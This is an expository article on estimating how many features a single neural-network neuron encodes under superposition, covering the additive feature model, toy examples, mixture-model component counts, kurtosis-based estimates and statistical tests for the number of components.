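# Estimating how many features a neuron encodes under superposition

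## Neurons, features and the number to be estimated

A neural network passes its input, such as a photograph or a sentence, through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activation vector, and each position in that list is a neuron. A layer of width d has d neurons, so it maps each input to a point in a d-dimensional activation space.

Networks would be much easier to interpret if each neuron responded to one recognisable thing. Some neurons do, but others respond to several unrelated things. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two such neurons in the image classifier ResNet50. One fires on lipstick and wild boars, and the other fires on clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. A common explanation is that the network represents more properties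 of its inputs than it has neurons, so several properties have to share a neuron. How many properties does a given neuron encode, and can we work out that number just by recording the neuron's value on many inputs?

### Features as directions

Such a property is usually called a "feature", a term with no settled definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. The choice affects the count. Under the first definition the count has no limit, because "cat plus car" is as much a feature as "cat". The second excludes anything the network has learned that people don't understand. The paper tentatively favours the third.

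What makes counting possible at all is a simple additive model. Each feature i has a value fᵢ, which is zero when the feature is absent, and a fixed direction wᵢ in activation space. The activation vector h is the sum of the directions, each scaled by its feature's value, plus noise:

h = Wf + noise

Here f is the list of feature values and W is the matrix whose columns are the directions. A neuron's value z is one coordinate of h, so it is a weighted sum too:

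z = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a_M f_M + ε

The weight aᵢ is the component of the direction wᵢ along the neuron's axis, and M is the number of features that reach the neuron. The term ε, with standard deviation σ, covers everything the model leaves out. The same formula holds for any activation direction, which is any unit vector u in activation space. Projecting h onto u gives one number per input, with weights aᵢ = u·wᵢ. A neuron is the special case in which u lies along an axis.

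The model requires only the step from feature values to activations to be linear, so the features themselves can be complicated functions of the input. The assumption that trained networks fit this model is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) notes an exception, which is that some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction.

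### Five features in two dimensions

A space of d dimensions can have at most d mutually perpendicular directions. Researchers had previously speculated that networks exceed this limit by using overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues built networks small enough to observe this.

In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compress five made-up features of differing importance into two numbers and then reconstruct all five. The decoder multiplies the two numbers by the transpose of W, adds a bias, and applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. When the features are always active, the network represents the two most important ones at right angles and drops the rest. When each feature is absent from 80 percent of inputs, the network represents four features in two pairs, and the features in each pair point in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it represents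 all five, and their directions form a pentagon.

This is superposition: the layer represents more features than it has dimensions, along overlapping directions. With one corner of an idealised pentagon on the first axis, the weights look like this:

| Feature | Angle | Weight on neuron 1 | Weight on neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| C | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 |
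| D | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| E | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Because the directions overlap, an active feature also affects the readings for other features. When only A is active, with value 1, a reading along B's direction gives 0.31 instead of 0, and a reading along C's gives −0.81. These unwanted contributions are called interference. The ReLU removes the negative ones, and a slightly negative bias reduces the positive ones. The arrangement works because the features are sparse. If each of five independent features is active on a tenth of inputs, about 92 percent of inputs have at most one active feature. Wider layers have room for far more features, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with d.

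*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) requires more than overlapping directions in its definition: some decoder must also recover each feature's value to within a stated error. Without this condition, the definition would cover networks that represent features whose values no decoder can recover. A single neuron can meet the condition with two features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example z = f₁ − f₂, where each feature independently takes the value 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A ReLU decoder errs only when both features are 1, because they cancel. It explains a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 99 percent at p = 0.01. No linear decoder explains more than half of that variance.

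Interference can sometimes be useful. Prieto and colleagues found that when features tend to occur together, a network can arrange them so that "December" helps to reconstruct "Christmas". The independent features used in the original toy experiments are a convenient starting point, but features in text are not independent.

### A polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition

If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to several features. But neurons can also respond to several features when the layer has enough neurons for each feature to have its own. For example, if two features lie along the axes of two neurons, rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes the neurons' activations 0.71f₁ − 0.71f₂ and 0.71f₁ + 0.71f₂. Both neurons now look polysemantic, but the feature directions are still at right angles, so the features do not interfere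 with each other, and reversing the rotation restores the original arrangement.

In some layers, nothing discourages such a rotation. For example, rotating a word embedding (the list of numbers with which a language model represents a word) doesn't change the network's output if the next layer's weights undo the rotation. Activation functions such as the ReLU, however, act on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons. Elhage and colleagues say that a layer with this property has a privileged basis, and they use the word "neuron" only for such layers. Ivanitskiy and colleagues use it for any coordinate. The statistics of z are the same either way, but without a privileged basis the count for a coordinate describes an arbitrary direction.

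A privileged basis does not guarantee one feature per neuron. Shi and colleagues discuss models that were wide enough to give every feature its own neuron, but in which several features still ended up on the same one. The random initial weights had happened to favour that neuron for all of them, and training kept the arrangement. Nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a real network comes from such accidents, how much from rotation and how much from superposition. So finding more than one feature on a neuron does not establish superposition, which requires the whole layer to have more features than its d dimensions.

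### Four meanings of the count

Even for one neuron, "the number of features" can mean at least four things, and each gives a different count for neuron 1 of the pentagon. Suppose that features are either on or off, that at most one is active at a time, and that the noise is small, with σ = 0.05.

Every feature has a nonzero weight on this neuron, so M = 5. Neuron 2 has M = 4, because A's direction has no component along it. This definition is the cleanest but the least practical. Trained weights are almost never exactly zero, so in a real network nearly every feature in the layer would count toward M.

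A tolerance excludes small weights. If only weights larger than 0.5 in absolute value count, A, C and D remain, and the answer is three. The answer then depends on the cutoff. The noise level σ is a natural scale for it, since a weight far below σ barely changes the distribution of z, but other choices are defensible.

Counts from weights can also be very high. Anders (2024), in *How polysemantic can one neuron be?*, used a sparse autoencoder to examine a small language model trained on children's stories. A sparse autoencoder is a second model that rebuilds activation vectors from a large dictionary of learned directions. Of the 32,768 directions in the dictionary, 475 had their largest weight on the same neuron. This count sets no minimum weight, so it can include directions spread thinly over many neurons. Among the directions Anders labelled, the easiest to interpret had little of their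 length along that neuron. The learned directions also need not match features of the network.

Someone without access to the feature directions can instead collect the inputs on which the neuron is most active and count the concepts among them. For neuron 1, all of these inputs contain A, so the count is one and the neuron appears to have a single meaning. Elhage and colleagues saw a similar effect in a larger toy network, where many neurons had one heavily weighted "primary" feature and several lighter "secondary" ones. The highest activations came almost entirely from the primary feature, and the mixture was visible only at lower activations.

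Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, used language-model agents to group the conditions behind a neuron's high-activation texts. They report averages of about 4.5 to 5.5 concepts per neuron in layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and about 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Because these counts come from high-activation texts, they are better read as the variety among strong activations than as values of M. The definition of "concept" also varies between papers. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), it means a cluster of inputs that produce similar activations, whether or not the network represents them as one property.

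The activation distribution is the spread of z over a stated set of inputs. For neuron 1, z is about 0 when no feature is active, 1 for A, 0.31 for B or E, and −0.81 for C or D, so its values form four clusters.

The same neuron thus encodes five, three, one or four features, depending on what one counts. Rotating the pentagon by ten degrees leaves the overlaps between features unchanged, but all five weights on the neuron now differ, and the neuron takes six distinct values instead of four. A cluster count depends on the direction and the set of inputs, so it can change while the set of features stays the same. Measures for a whole layer, such as the "effective features" per neuron in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), are averages and do not determine how many features any single neuron encodes.

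### Why researchers want the number

Interest in this number comes mainly from mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Elhage and colleagues argue that a complete list of a model's features would be a powerful tool for showing that the model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive. If a layer has one feature per neuron, the list of features is the list of neurons, but under superposition nobody knows in advance how long the list should be. Someone building a sparse autoencoder's dictionary would also like to know that length. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) describes the number of features that models actually use as poorly understood, and Elhage and colleagues list a statistical test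 for superposition among their open questions.

### Mixture models

Statisticians have long worked on a problem similar to estimating the cluster count. In 1893 the biologist Walter Weldon noticed that a histogram of body proportions in female shore crabs was lopsided, and suspected that the population was splitting in two. The next year Karl Pearson fitted the data with the sum of two bell curves, as Green (2017) recounts in *Introduction to finite mixtures*.

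Pearson's curve is a mixture model. It treats each crab as a draw in two steps: chance first picks a group, and then a measurement from that group's own distribution. The group distributions are the components, and the probabilities of picking each group are the mixing weights, which add up to 1. With k bell-shaped components, the density of a measurement z is

g(z) = π₁N(z; μ₁, σ₁²) + … + π_k N(z; μ_k, σ_k²)

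where πⱼ is the mixing weight of component j, and N(z; μⱼ, σⱼ²) is the normal density with its mean and variance. For the crabs k = 2, which leaves five numbers to estimate: two means, two standard deviations and one mixing weight, since the other weight is whatever remains. The number k is the model order. Pearson assumed it. Estimating it from the data is harder, partly because components need not show up as separate peaks. Green gives a mixture of three normal distributions whose density has a single peak.

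Green also passes on a warning that components correspond to real groups in the population only in some applications. In others, they are just a flexible way to draw a curve, and the fitted groups are easily mistaken for real ones.

In the simplest case of the additive model, a neuron receives one on-off feature with weight a and firing probability p, plus normal noise. Its value then follows a mixture of two normal distributions, as in the crab data. One is centered at 0 with mixing weight 1 − p, and the other at a with mixing weight p. The separation Δ between the two means is |a|, or |a|/σ in units of the noise. Because one feature produces two components, k and M differ even in this case.

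## How several features shape one neuron's activation distribution

One on-off feature gives a neuron two clusters of values. With several features, the neuron's activation is z = a₁f₁ + … + a_M f_M + ε. When the feature values are fixed, only the noise ε varies, so z follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, centred on the weighted sum of the feature values. This sum is the neuron's level. Across many inputs the level varies, and z follows a mixture with one component per level. Each component's mixing weight is the share of inputs on which the neuron has that level. For on-off features, the number of components k is the number of different totals that the weights can make.

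### From combinations of features to components

Suppose that at most one of the M features is on at a time, as in the pentagon example. The neuron's activation distribution then has up to M + 1 components, one at zero and one at each of the M weights, with fewer if some of these levels coincide. The pentagon's whole layer has six clusters in two dimensions, one for each feature and one for inputs with no feature. Neuron 1 has only four components, because B and E have the same weight on it, and so do C and D. Neuron 2 has five, because A has zero weight on it and so shares a component with the inputs that have no feature. *Learning Sparse Mixture Models* (Ba, 2022) gives the general rule that looking at only some coordinates of a mixture can merge components but never add any, and that merged components have their mixing weights added together.

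If the features fire independently, any subset of them can be on together. There are 2^M subsets, so there are up to 2^M components. Three features already show how much the weights matter:

| Features on | Level, weights 1, 2, 4 | Level, weights 1, 1, 1 | Probability of each combination, p = 0.1 | Same, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.729 | 0.970 |
| One | 1, 2 or 4 | 1 | 0.081 | 0.0098 |
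| Two | 3, 5 or 6 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.0001 |
| All three | 7 | 3 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

A neuron that responds to three on/off features with weights 1, 2 and 4 has eight activation levels, because each combination of active features gives a different total. If the weights are equal, it has only four levels, because the total depends only on how many features are active.

The number of components therefore gives a lower bound on the number of features, M, that depends on how the features are assumed to fire. Eight components require at least seven features if only one can be on at a time, but at least three if the features are independent. Neither assumption gives an upper bound, because additional features can always share existing activation levels.

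The histogram also depends on how often the features are active. At p = 0.01, a sample of 10,000 inputs would contain about one input at each of levels 3, 5 and 6, and almost certainly none at level 7, so the histogram would show only four of the eight clusters. Rare independent features therefore look much like mutually exclusive ones, but only while the average number of active features, s = Mp, is well below one. With 100 features at p = 0.01, s = 1 and two or more features are active in 26 percent of inputs.

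Weights of opposite sign can cancel. In the example z = f₁ − f₂ from Shi and colleagues, the four on/off combinations of the features give only three activation levels. They also place three features at 120 degrees to each other in the plane of a two-neuron layer. A neuron aligned with one of these features has weights 1, −½ and −½, and the eight combinations give five levels. When all three features are on with equal values, they cancel on both neurons, so even a decoder that reads the whole layer cannot distinguish that input from one with no features on.

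### Many weak features merge into one bell curve

The number of possible levels soon grows too large to be useful. Twenty independent features with unrelated weights can produce 1,048,576 levels. If the weights are positive and add up to 20, the average gap between neighbouring levels is about 0.00002. Noise with σ = 0.05 is more than 2,000 times wider than that gap, so no histogram could show the separate components, even though they are still in the formula.

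The central limit theorem determines the shape of the histogram. A sum of many independent contributions, none of which dominates, is approximately normal whatever the shape of each contribution. Sparse features are far from normally distributed, but their superposition looks more normal as more features are added. Elhage and colleagues mention this in a footnote about generative models, which are often designed on the assumption that their internal variables are normally distributed, and suggest that this assumption may push some of these models towards superposition.

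Suppose the weights are equal, p = 0.1 and σ = 0.1, and the weights shrink as M grows so that the features always contribute a variance of 1. With 10 features, neighbouring levels are 1.05 apart, more than ten times σ, and the peaks are obvious. With 1,000 features, the levels are only 0.105 apart, about one σ, and the mixture's 1,001 components merge into a single smooth hump.

How quickly the hump becomes normal depends on how many features are active at once, not just on M. With a hundred features at p = 0.01, an average of one is active per input. More than a third of inputs have no active features, and the distribution is still strongly lopsided.

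Neurons may also have a few strong weights among many weak ones. Shi and colleagues split a reading along some direction into the signal from the feature of interest, the cross-talk from other features, and a residual. When the cross-talk comes from many weak features, it acts like additional noise. Ivanitskiy and colleagues work with independent on-off features, for which each interfering feature adds a variance of p(1 − p) times its squared overlap with the direction. The strong features then produce the visible clusters, and each cluster has a variance of

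σ² + p(1 − p) × (sum of the squared weak weights)

In a layer whose feature directions have length 1 and are spread evenly through its d dimensions, the squared overlaps of one feature with all the features, including itself, add up to the number of features divided by d. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the sum is 10, of which the other features account for 9. If each feature fires with probability p = 0.001, the interference along that feature's direction has a standard deviation of 0.095, so the feature's own cluster, at 1, is about ten standard deviations from zero. At p = 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.30, and the separation falls to a little over three. The feature's weight is the same in both cases, and it is harder to see at p = 0.01 only because the other features fire more often.

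Features can still be recoverable from the whole layer when a single neuron's clusters have merged into one hump. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that a ReLU decoder applied to the whole layer can, with high probability, identify exactly which features are active. Their result requires low overlaps, nearly even spacing, and an expected number of active features well below d divided by the logarithm of the number of features.

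### Graded and correlated features

On-off features are the easiest to count. In their toy experiments, Elhage and colleagues used graded features, which are zero on most inputs and otherwise take any value between 0 and 1 with equal probability. Such a feature adds a plateau from zero to its weight, blurred by the noise, rather than a narrow cluster at its weight.

For example, suppose three graded features have weights 1, 2 and 4, and each is active on 10 percent of inputs, never together. Apart from the peak at zero, the density of z is 0.175 between 0 and 1, 0.075 between 1 and 2, and 0.025 between 2 and 4. The histogram therefore has three steps, one for each feature. A method that looks for bell-shaped clusters would need several to approximate each step, so its number of clusters, k, would not match the number of features.

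The steps also depend on the feature values being uniformly distributed. Elhage and colleagues call that choice arbitrary and say that an exponential or power-law distribution would also be very natural. With exponential values, each feature adds a smooth tail, so there are no edges to count.

Correlations between features change the mixing weights, and in extreme cases they remove levels. If the features with weights 1 and 2 always fire together, only four of the eight levels remain: 0, 3, 4 and 7. The pair then can't be distinguished from a single feature with weight 3 using z alone.

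A shared cause can also create clusters that correspond to no feature. Suppose that 1,000 features each have weight 0.1 on a neuron, and that each fires on 1 percent of prose passages and 5 percent of code passages, independently within each kind of text. Then z is roughly normal within each kind, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3 for prose, and a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.7 for code. The histogram has two distinct bell curves. A clustering method that found two components would be correct, but the components correspond to the two kinds of text rather than to the neuron's 1,000 features.

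### A count from the shape of the merged curve

When the clusters have merged, the shape of the distribution still contains some information about the number of features. Other things being equal, the closer the distribution is to normal, the more features have contributed. Excess kurtosis measures one kind of departure from normality. It is zero for a normal distribution and positive when extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution, as they are for a feature that is usually off.

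The derivation uses cumulants, which are numbers that summarize a distribution. The second cumulant is the variance. The fourth cumulant is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, minus three times the squared variance. Dividing the fourth cumulant by the squared variance gives the excess kurtosis.

Cumulants are convenient here for three reasons. Those of independent quantities add. Multiplying a quantity by a multiplies its variance by a² and its fourth cumulant by a⁴. And normal noise has a fourth cumulant of zero. If every feature has variance v and fourth cumulant c, it follows that

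variance of z = v Σaᵢ² + σ²

fourth cumulant of z = c Σaᵢ⁴

Without noise, the excess kurtosis of z is one feature's excess kurtosis, c/v², multiplied by Σaᵢ⁴/(Σaᵢ²)². With M equal weights, the second factor is 1/M, so M is one feature's excess kurtosis divided by that of z.

For an on-off feature that is active with probability p, the excess kurtosis is [1 − 6p(1 − p)] / [p(1 − p)], which is about 95 at p = 0.01. A neuron with 100 such features has an excess kurtosis of about 0.95, so dividing 95 by 0.95 gives the number of features, 100.

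The same relation has long been used in independent component analysis, which separates mixed signals such as several voices picked up by several microphones. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) describes the classical approach. A mixture tends to be closer to a normal distribution than its sources are, so one finds the sources by searching for the directions in which the mixture is least normal, as measured by kurtosis. The method here uses kurtosis to count the sources instead.

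With unequal weights, the calculation returns something other than M. It returns

(Σaᵢ²)² / Σaᵢ⁴

which is an effective number of features, also known as the participation ratio. It equals M when all the weights have the same size and falls towards 1 as one weight comes to dominate. Bi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A 1/R Law for Kurtosis Contrast in Balanced Mixtures*, prove a version for sources that need not be alike. The excess kurtosis of the mixture is at most of the order of the largest source kurtosis divided by this ratio.

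The effective number can be far below M. If one feature has weight 1 and 99 others have weight 0.1, the effective number is 3.9. If the weights follow a normal distribution centred on zero, as they roughly do when feature directions are random in a wide layer, it is about M/3. A researcher with good reason to expect such weights could multiply by three to estimate M, but could not get that reason from one neuron's activations alone.

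If the pentagon's five features fire independently and have the same distribution, the effective number is 3.33 for neuron 1, neuron 2 and every other direction in the plane. This is one advantage over a cluster count, which changes when the pentagon turns by ten degrees.

The effective number of features depends on the definition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* takes the exponential of an entropy, computed from how activity is distributed over the latents of a sparse autoencoder. In the example with one strong feature and 99 weak ones, applying the same formula to each feature's share of the squared weights gives about 20 instead of 3.9, because the entropy counts a long tail of weak features more heavily. Both numbers are valid but measure different things, so a paper that reports "effective features" needs to specify which formula it used.

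The kurtosis estimate also depends on assumptions about noise, firing rates and independence. The table shows the estimated count for a neuron with 100 features when one assumption fails. Each estimate uses the true excess kurtosis but assumes that the features are independent, on-off and equally weighted, with p = 0.01 and no noise.

| What is true of the 100 features | Excess kurtosis of z | Count returned |
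|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 0.95 | 100 |
| Normal noise, with σ half the size of a weight | 0.61 | 157 |
| p is 0.02 instead of 0.01 | 0.45 | 211 |
| Values are uniform between 0 and 1 when active | 1.75 | 54 |
| Features fire in ten groups of ten, always together | 9.5 | 10 |
| One weight is 1 and the other 99 are 0.1 | 24 | 4 |

Normal noise raises the estimated count because it adds to the variance but not to the fourth cumulant. It multiplies the estimate by (1 + r)², where r is the noise variance divided by the variance from the features, so the estimate is four times too high when the two variances are equal. If σ is known, subtracting σ² from the variance before dividing corrects this. But there is rarely an independent measurement of ε, because it covers everything the additive model leaves out. If ε isn't normal, it also has a fourth cumulant and can bias the count in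 either direction.

Not knowing the firing probability p is a more fundamental problem. For rare features, the excess kurtosis of one feature is close to 1/p, so the neuron's is close to 1/(Mp). The shape of the distribution therefore depends mainly on Mp, the average number of features on at once, and a hundred features at p = 0.01 look almost the same as fifty at p = 0.02. Calculating M from s requires a value of p from another source.

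Common features cause a different problem because their excess kurtosis can be negative. For an on-off feature, it falls to zero at p ≈ 0.21 and reaches −2 at p = 0.5. If a neuron receives both rare and common features, their positive and negative contributions can cancel, and the formula would then return an enormous count. A feature with normally distributed values contributes nothing to the fourth cumulant, so it cannot be distinguished from noise by this measure. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* makes the same point about signal separation, where normally distributed sources cannot be recovered.

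Even when every assumption holds, the estimate needs plenty of data, because rare extreme values dominate an average of fourth powers. With 100 features at p = 0.01 and 10,000 inputs, the standard error of the excess kurtosis is about 0.17. An error of that size would change the estimated count from 100 to about 85 or 120, depending on its direction. Bi and colleagues show that the excess kurtosis can be distinguished from sampling error only when the number of sources is below roughly the largest source kurtosis times √n. With 10,000 inputs, that limit is on the order of 9,500 for the features in this example and about 200 for features with an excess kurtosis of 2.

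### What the activation function does to the components

Everything so far concerns the weighted sum z. In many layers, an activation function then transforms that sum, and "neuron" often refers to the result. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of language models, uses the term only for values immediately after the activation function. Under that definition, the measured distribution is of the transformed value, and its components can look quite different from those of z.

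Neuron 1 of the pentagon has clusters at −0.81, 0, 0.31 and 1. A ReLU moves the lowest cluster, which comes from C and D, to zero, where it merges with the cluster for inputs with no feature and leaves three clusters. The ReLU also turns the negative half of the noise around zero into a spike at zero, so the lowest cluster is no longer bell-shaped. If the network adds a bias of −0.4 before the ReLU, nearly all of the cluster for B and E also moves to zero, and only A's cluster remains above it. Removing interference this way therefore also removes evidence needed to count the features.

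The kurtosis estimate fails badly here. If a neuron receives so many weak features that z is exactly normal, z has an excess kurtosis of zero. When the ReLU cuts at the mean, the output has an excess kurtosis of 2.4, and dividing 95 by 2.4 gives about 39 features. When the ReLU cuts one standard deviation above the mean, the excess kurtosis is 19.9 and the estimate falls to about 5. Both estimates depend only on where the ReLU cuts, not on the number of features.

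*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* deals with the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that many language models use. It multiplies each value by the probability that a standard normal variable is smaller, so moderately negative values shrink but don't become zero. The pentagon's four levels become about −0.17, 0, 0.19 and 0.84, so all four clusters remain, but their widths now differ. The GELU curve is almost flat near −0.81, which narrows that cluster to a small fraction of its original width, while the top cluster becomes slightly wider. Very negative values become almost zero, so a feature with weight −4 would end up at −0.0001, among the inputs with no feature.

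The simplest remedy is to record the neuron's value before the activation function. That value is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant, so the additive model applies to it whenever it applies to those outputs. The constant only shifts the distribution. Researchers who have only the value after the activation function can still fit a mixture, but it needs a separate spike at zero and truncated components, and it won't reveal features that push the neuron below the cutoff.

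### Two features stored at different offsets

In the additive model, an inactive feature contributes zero and an active one moves z away from zero along a fixed line. Networks could in principle store features in other ways, which would change how clusters relate to features.

One such scheme lets a neuron encode two features and keep them distinct, provided exactly one is active on each input. It was proposed in an online forum, in reply to a sceptic who argued that if a neuron's activation rises with either dog heads or car fronts, later layers cannot tell which was present, so the network must be treating them as the same thing. In the scheme, the active feature's value is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The neuron stores that value plus a large offset μ if the first feature is active, and the value minus μ if the second is. A later layer can identify the active feature from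 the sign, then remove the offset to recover the value. With μ = 4, the sign is wrong on about one input in 30,000.

The resulting distribution has two bell curves, centred at +μ and −μ, so k and M are both 2, but this agreement is fragile. The width of each curve here is the spread of the feature's values, whereas in the additive model with on-off features the width is noise. The same neuron can also be described additively, as μg + v, where g is +1 or −1 and v is a graded value. That description also has two features, but they are "which property" and "how much of it" rather than the original dog head and car front. The sceptic moved towards a similar view, suggesting that such a network would have a concept for which people lack a short description. The participant who proposed the scheme offered it as an illustration and knew of no practical network shown to use it.

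Elhage and colleagues discuss a more extreme form of compression in an appendix, which packs two numbers x and y, each between 0 and 1, into a single number t. If x is quantized to ten steps, the first decimal digit of t is the first digit of x, and the remaining digits are those of y. For example, x = 0.37 and y = 0.52 give t = 0.352. If x and y are independent and uniform, t is also uniform, so its histogram is flat and shows no clusters, even though the neuron encodes y in full and x to one digit.

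They doubt that networks use this kind of code widely. It requires sharp jumps that are hard to learn, and the network would have to unpack the numbers before it could do most of its linear computation with them. Still, a flat histogram from two features shows how much a count based on clusters depends on the additive model.

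## Methods for estimating the number of mixture components

Several statistical methods estimate the number of components k from n recorded activations. Inferring the number of features M from k requires a further assumption about how the features fire. The methods also treat the activations as independent draws from one distribution, but neighbouring words in a passage tend to activate a neuron in related ways. As a result, 10,000 words from a few long documents contain less information than 10,000 words from different documents.

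### Fitting several mixtures and choosing one

The most common approach is to fit mixtures with one component, then two, then three, and compare the fits. The usual fitting algorithm, expectation-maximisation (EM), starts from guessed means, mixing weights and variance, and calculates the probability that each activation came from each component. It then uses those probabilities to re-estimate the means, weights and variance, and repeats both steps until the fit stops improving. The measure of fit for a mixture with k components is the log-likelihood ℓ_k, the sum of the logarithms of the fitted density at all n activations. EM can stop at a local maximum of ℓ_k, so researchers usually run it from several starting points.

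A bigger mixture can always fit at least as well as a smaller one, so the log-likelihood alone would favour the biggest mixture tried. The remedy is a penalty for each parameter. A mixture of k normal components with a common variance has k means, k − 1 free weights and one variance, or 2k parameters. Celeux, Frühwirth-Schnatter and Robert (2018), in *Model Selection for Mixture Models*, review three criteria, which for this mixture become

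AIC(k) = −2ℓ_k + 4k

BIC(k) = −2ℓ_k + 2k log n

ICL(k) = BIC(k) + 2E_k

The best k is the one with the smallest criterion value. AIC and BIC are the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, and ICL is the integrated complete-data likelihood. E_k is the entropy of the assignments of the n activations to components. It is zero when each activation belongs to a single component with probability 1, and it reaches n log k when each activation is equally likely to belong to any of the k components.

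Each extra component adds two parameters. Under AIC, a component is worth adding if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 2. Under BIC, the rise must be more than log n, which is 6.9 for 1,000 inputs. Under ICL, it must be more than log n plus the added entropy. The table applies these rules to 1,000 activations from two equally common components.

| Separation | Expected rise from a second component | Rise needed, AIC | Rise needed, BIC | Rise needed, ICL |
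|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 10 | 2 | 6.9 | 363 |
| 3σ | 63 | 2 | 6.9 | 173 |
| 4σ | 172 | 2 | 6.9 | 67 |

At a separation of 2σ the density has only one peak, but AIC and BIC would still usually find both components. BIC could miss one in some samples, because the rise varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about 4. ICL gives one component at 2σ and also at 3σ, where the histogram has two visible peaks. ICL is designed to count groups that the data can be sorted into, and at 3σ too many activations could belong to either component.

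The right criterion therefore depends on the purpose, but BIC has the best theoretical support for estimating the true k. Celeux and colleagues report a proof that BIC is consistent when the component densities are bounded, as they are for normal components with a common variance. A consistent criterion's probability of choosing the true k approaches 1 as n grows. The bound matters because a component with its own variance can shrink onto a single activation, which sends the likelihood to infinity. AIC is not consistent and tends to choose too many components. A close relative of ICL has also been proved consistent, but for a k defined partly by how well the components separate the data. This k can be smaller than the number of components that generated the data.

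None of the three methods needs σ or the smallest mixing weight in advance, since EM estimates both, but all three need the component shape. When the assumed shape is wrong, extra components keep improving the fit, and Celeux and colleagues warn that on real data BIC often chooses a large k, sometimes the largest tested.

Nguyen, Fryer and McLachlan (2021), in *Order selection with confidence for finite mixture models*, tried AIC and BIC on data with known groups. For 342 penguins of three species, with four body measurements each, AIC gave four components and BIC gave three. For 2,370 cells from what were in effect four subpopulations, AIC gave seven and BIC gave five, possibly because the cell groups are not normally distributed.

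How a mixture is fitted can affect the estimated number of components as much as the choice of criterion. Celeux et al. and Nguyen et al. both fitted bivariate normal mixtures to the same 272 eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser. For Celeux et al., BIC selected three components by a small margin and ICL selected two by a clear margin. The third component seemed to correct for non-normality in one of two obvious clusters. For Nguyen et al., BIC selected two. Neither paper explains the difference, but EM stopping at different local maxima could produce it.

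### Testing k components against k + 1

Another approach is to test whether k components are enough. The test statistic is twice the rise in log-likelihood from adding one more component. In ordinary models, when the smaller model is true, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per extra parameter. With two extra parameters, a value above 5.99 would then be significant at the 5 percent level.

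That rule fails for mixtures. Its derivation assumes that only one setting of the larger model's parameters reproduces the smaller model, and that this setting lies in the interior of the allowed range. A mixture of k + 1 components can reproduce a mixture of k in infinitely many ways. The extra component can have zero weight, which is at the edge of the allowed range and leaves its mean free, or it can share an existing component's mean and take any part of that component's weight. Fitting the extra mean amounts to searching the whole histogram for the bump that most improves the fit, so chance alone produces large values of the statistic. *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings* (2022), a review, notes that the statistic has no finite limiting distribution without extra conditions.

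The statistic's limiting distribution is known exactly in the simplest case, where both components are fully known and only the weight of the second is in question. If the true weight is zero, the best estimate and the statistic are both zero about half the time. The rest of the time, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. *Parametric estimation and tests through divergences and duality technique* (2008) gives this limit, which lowers the 5 percent cutoff from 3.84 to 2.71. For a neuron, though, anyone who knew both components in advance would already know most of what the method is meant to estimate.

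The usual substitute is the parametric bootstrap, which replaces the theoretical distribution with a simulated one. *An Overview of Mixture Models* (2008) lists the steps:

1. Fit mixtures with k and k + 1 components to the activations, and calculate the statistic.
2. Simulate many datasets of the same size from the fitted k-component mixture.
3. Fit both mixtures to every simulated dataset, and calculate the statistic each time.
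4. Take as the p-value the share of simulated statistics at least as large as the real one.
5. If the p-value is small, reject k and test k + 1 against k + 2. Otherwise stop.

With 99 simulated datasets, each comparison takes 200 fits, so one comparison for each neuron in a layer of 4,096 would take about 820,000. The simulations also come from a fitted mixture rather than the true one, which biases the p-value, and *An Overview of Mixture Models* cautions that the approximation may be poor. *Testing for Homogeneity in Mixture Models* (2013) proves that bootstrap cutoffs are consistent for testing whether there is just one component. Like the information criteria, the bootstrap requires choosing a component shape but not σ or the smallest weight.

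A newer test splits the data so that it doesn't need the missing distribution. *Universal Inference* (2019) introduced the idea, and Nguyen and colleagues applied it to counting components. They fit a mixture with more than k components to one half of the data and calculate its likelihood on the other half. They then divide by the highest likelihood that any k-component mixture achieves on that second half. If k components are enough, this ratio averages at most 1, because the larger mixture was fitted without the second half. A ratio above 20 therefore has a probability of at most 5 percent, whatever the sample size. Twice the natural log of 20 is 5.99, which is the same cutoff as in the failed chi-squared test but is valid here.

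Increasing k from 1 until the test no longer rejects k components gives a lower bound on the number of components, with 95 percent confidence. There is no matching upper bound, because additional components could be too rare or too close to existing ones to noticeably change the distribution. For on-off features with normal noise, a lower bound of four components implies at least two features if they fire independently, or at least three if they never fire together.

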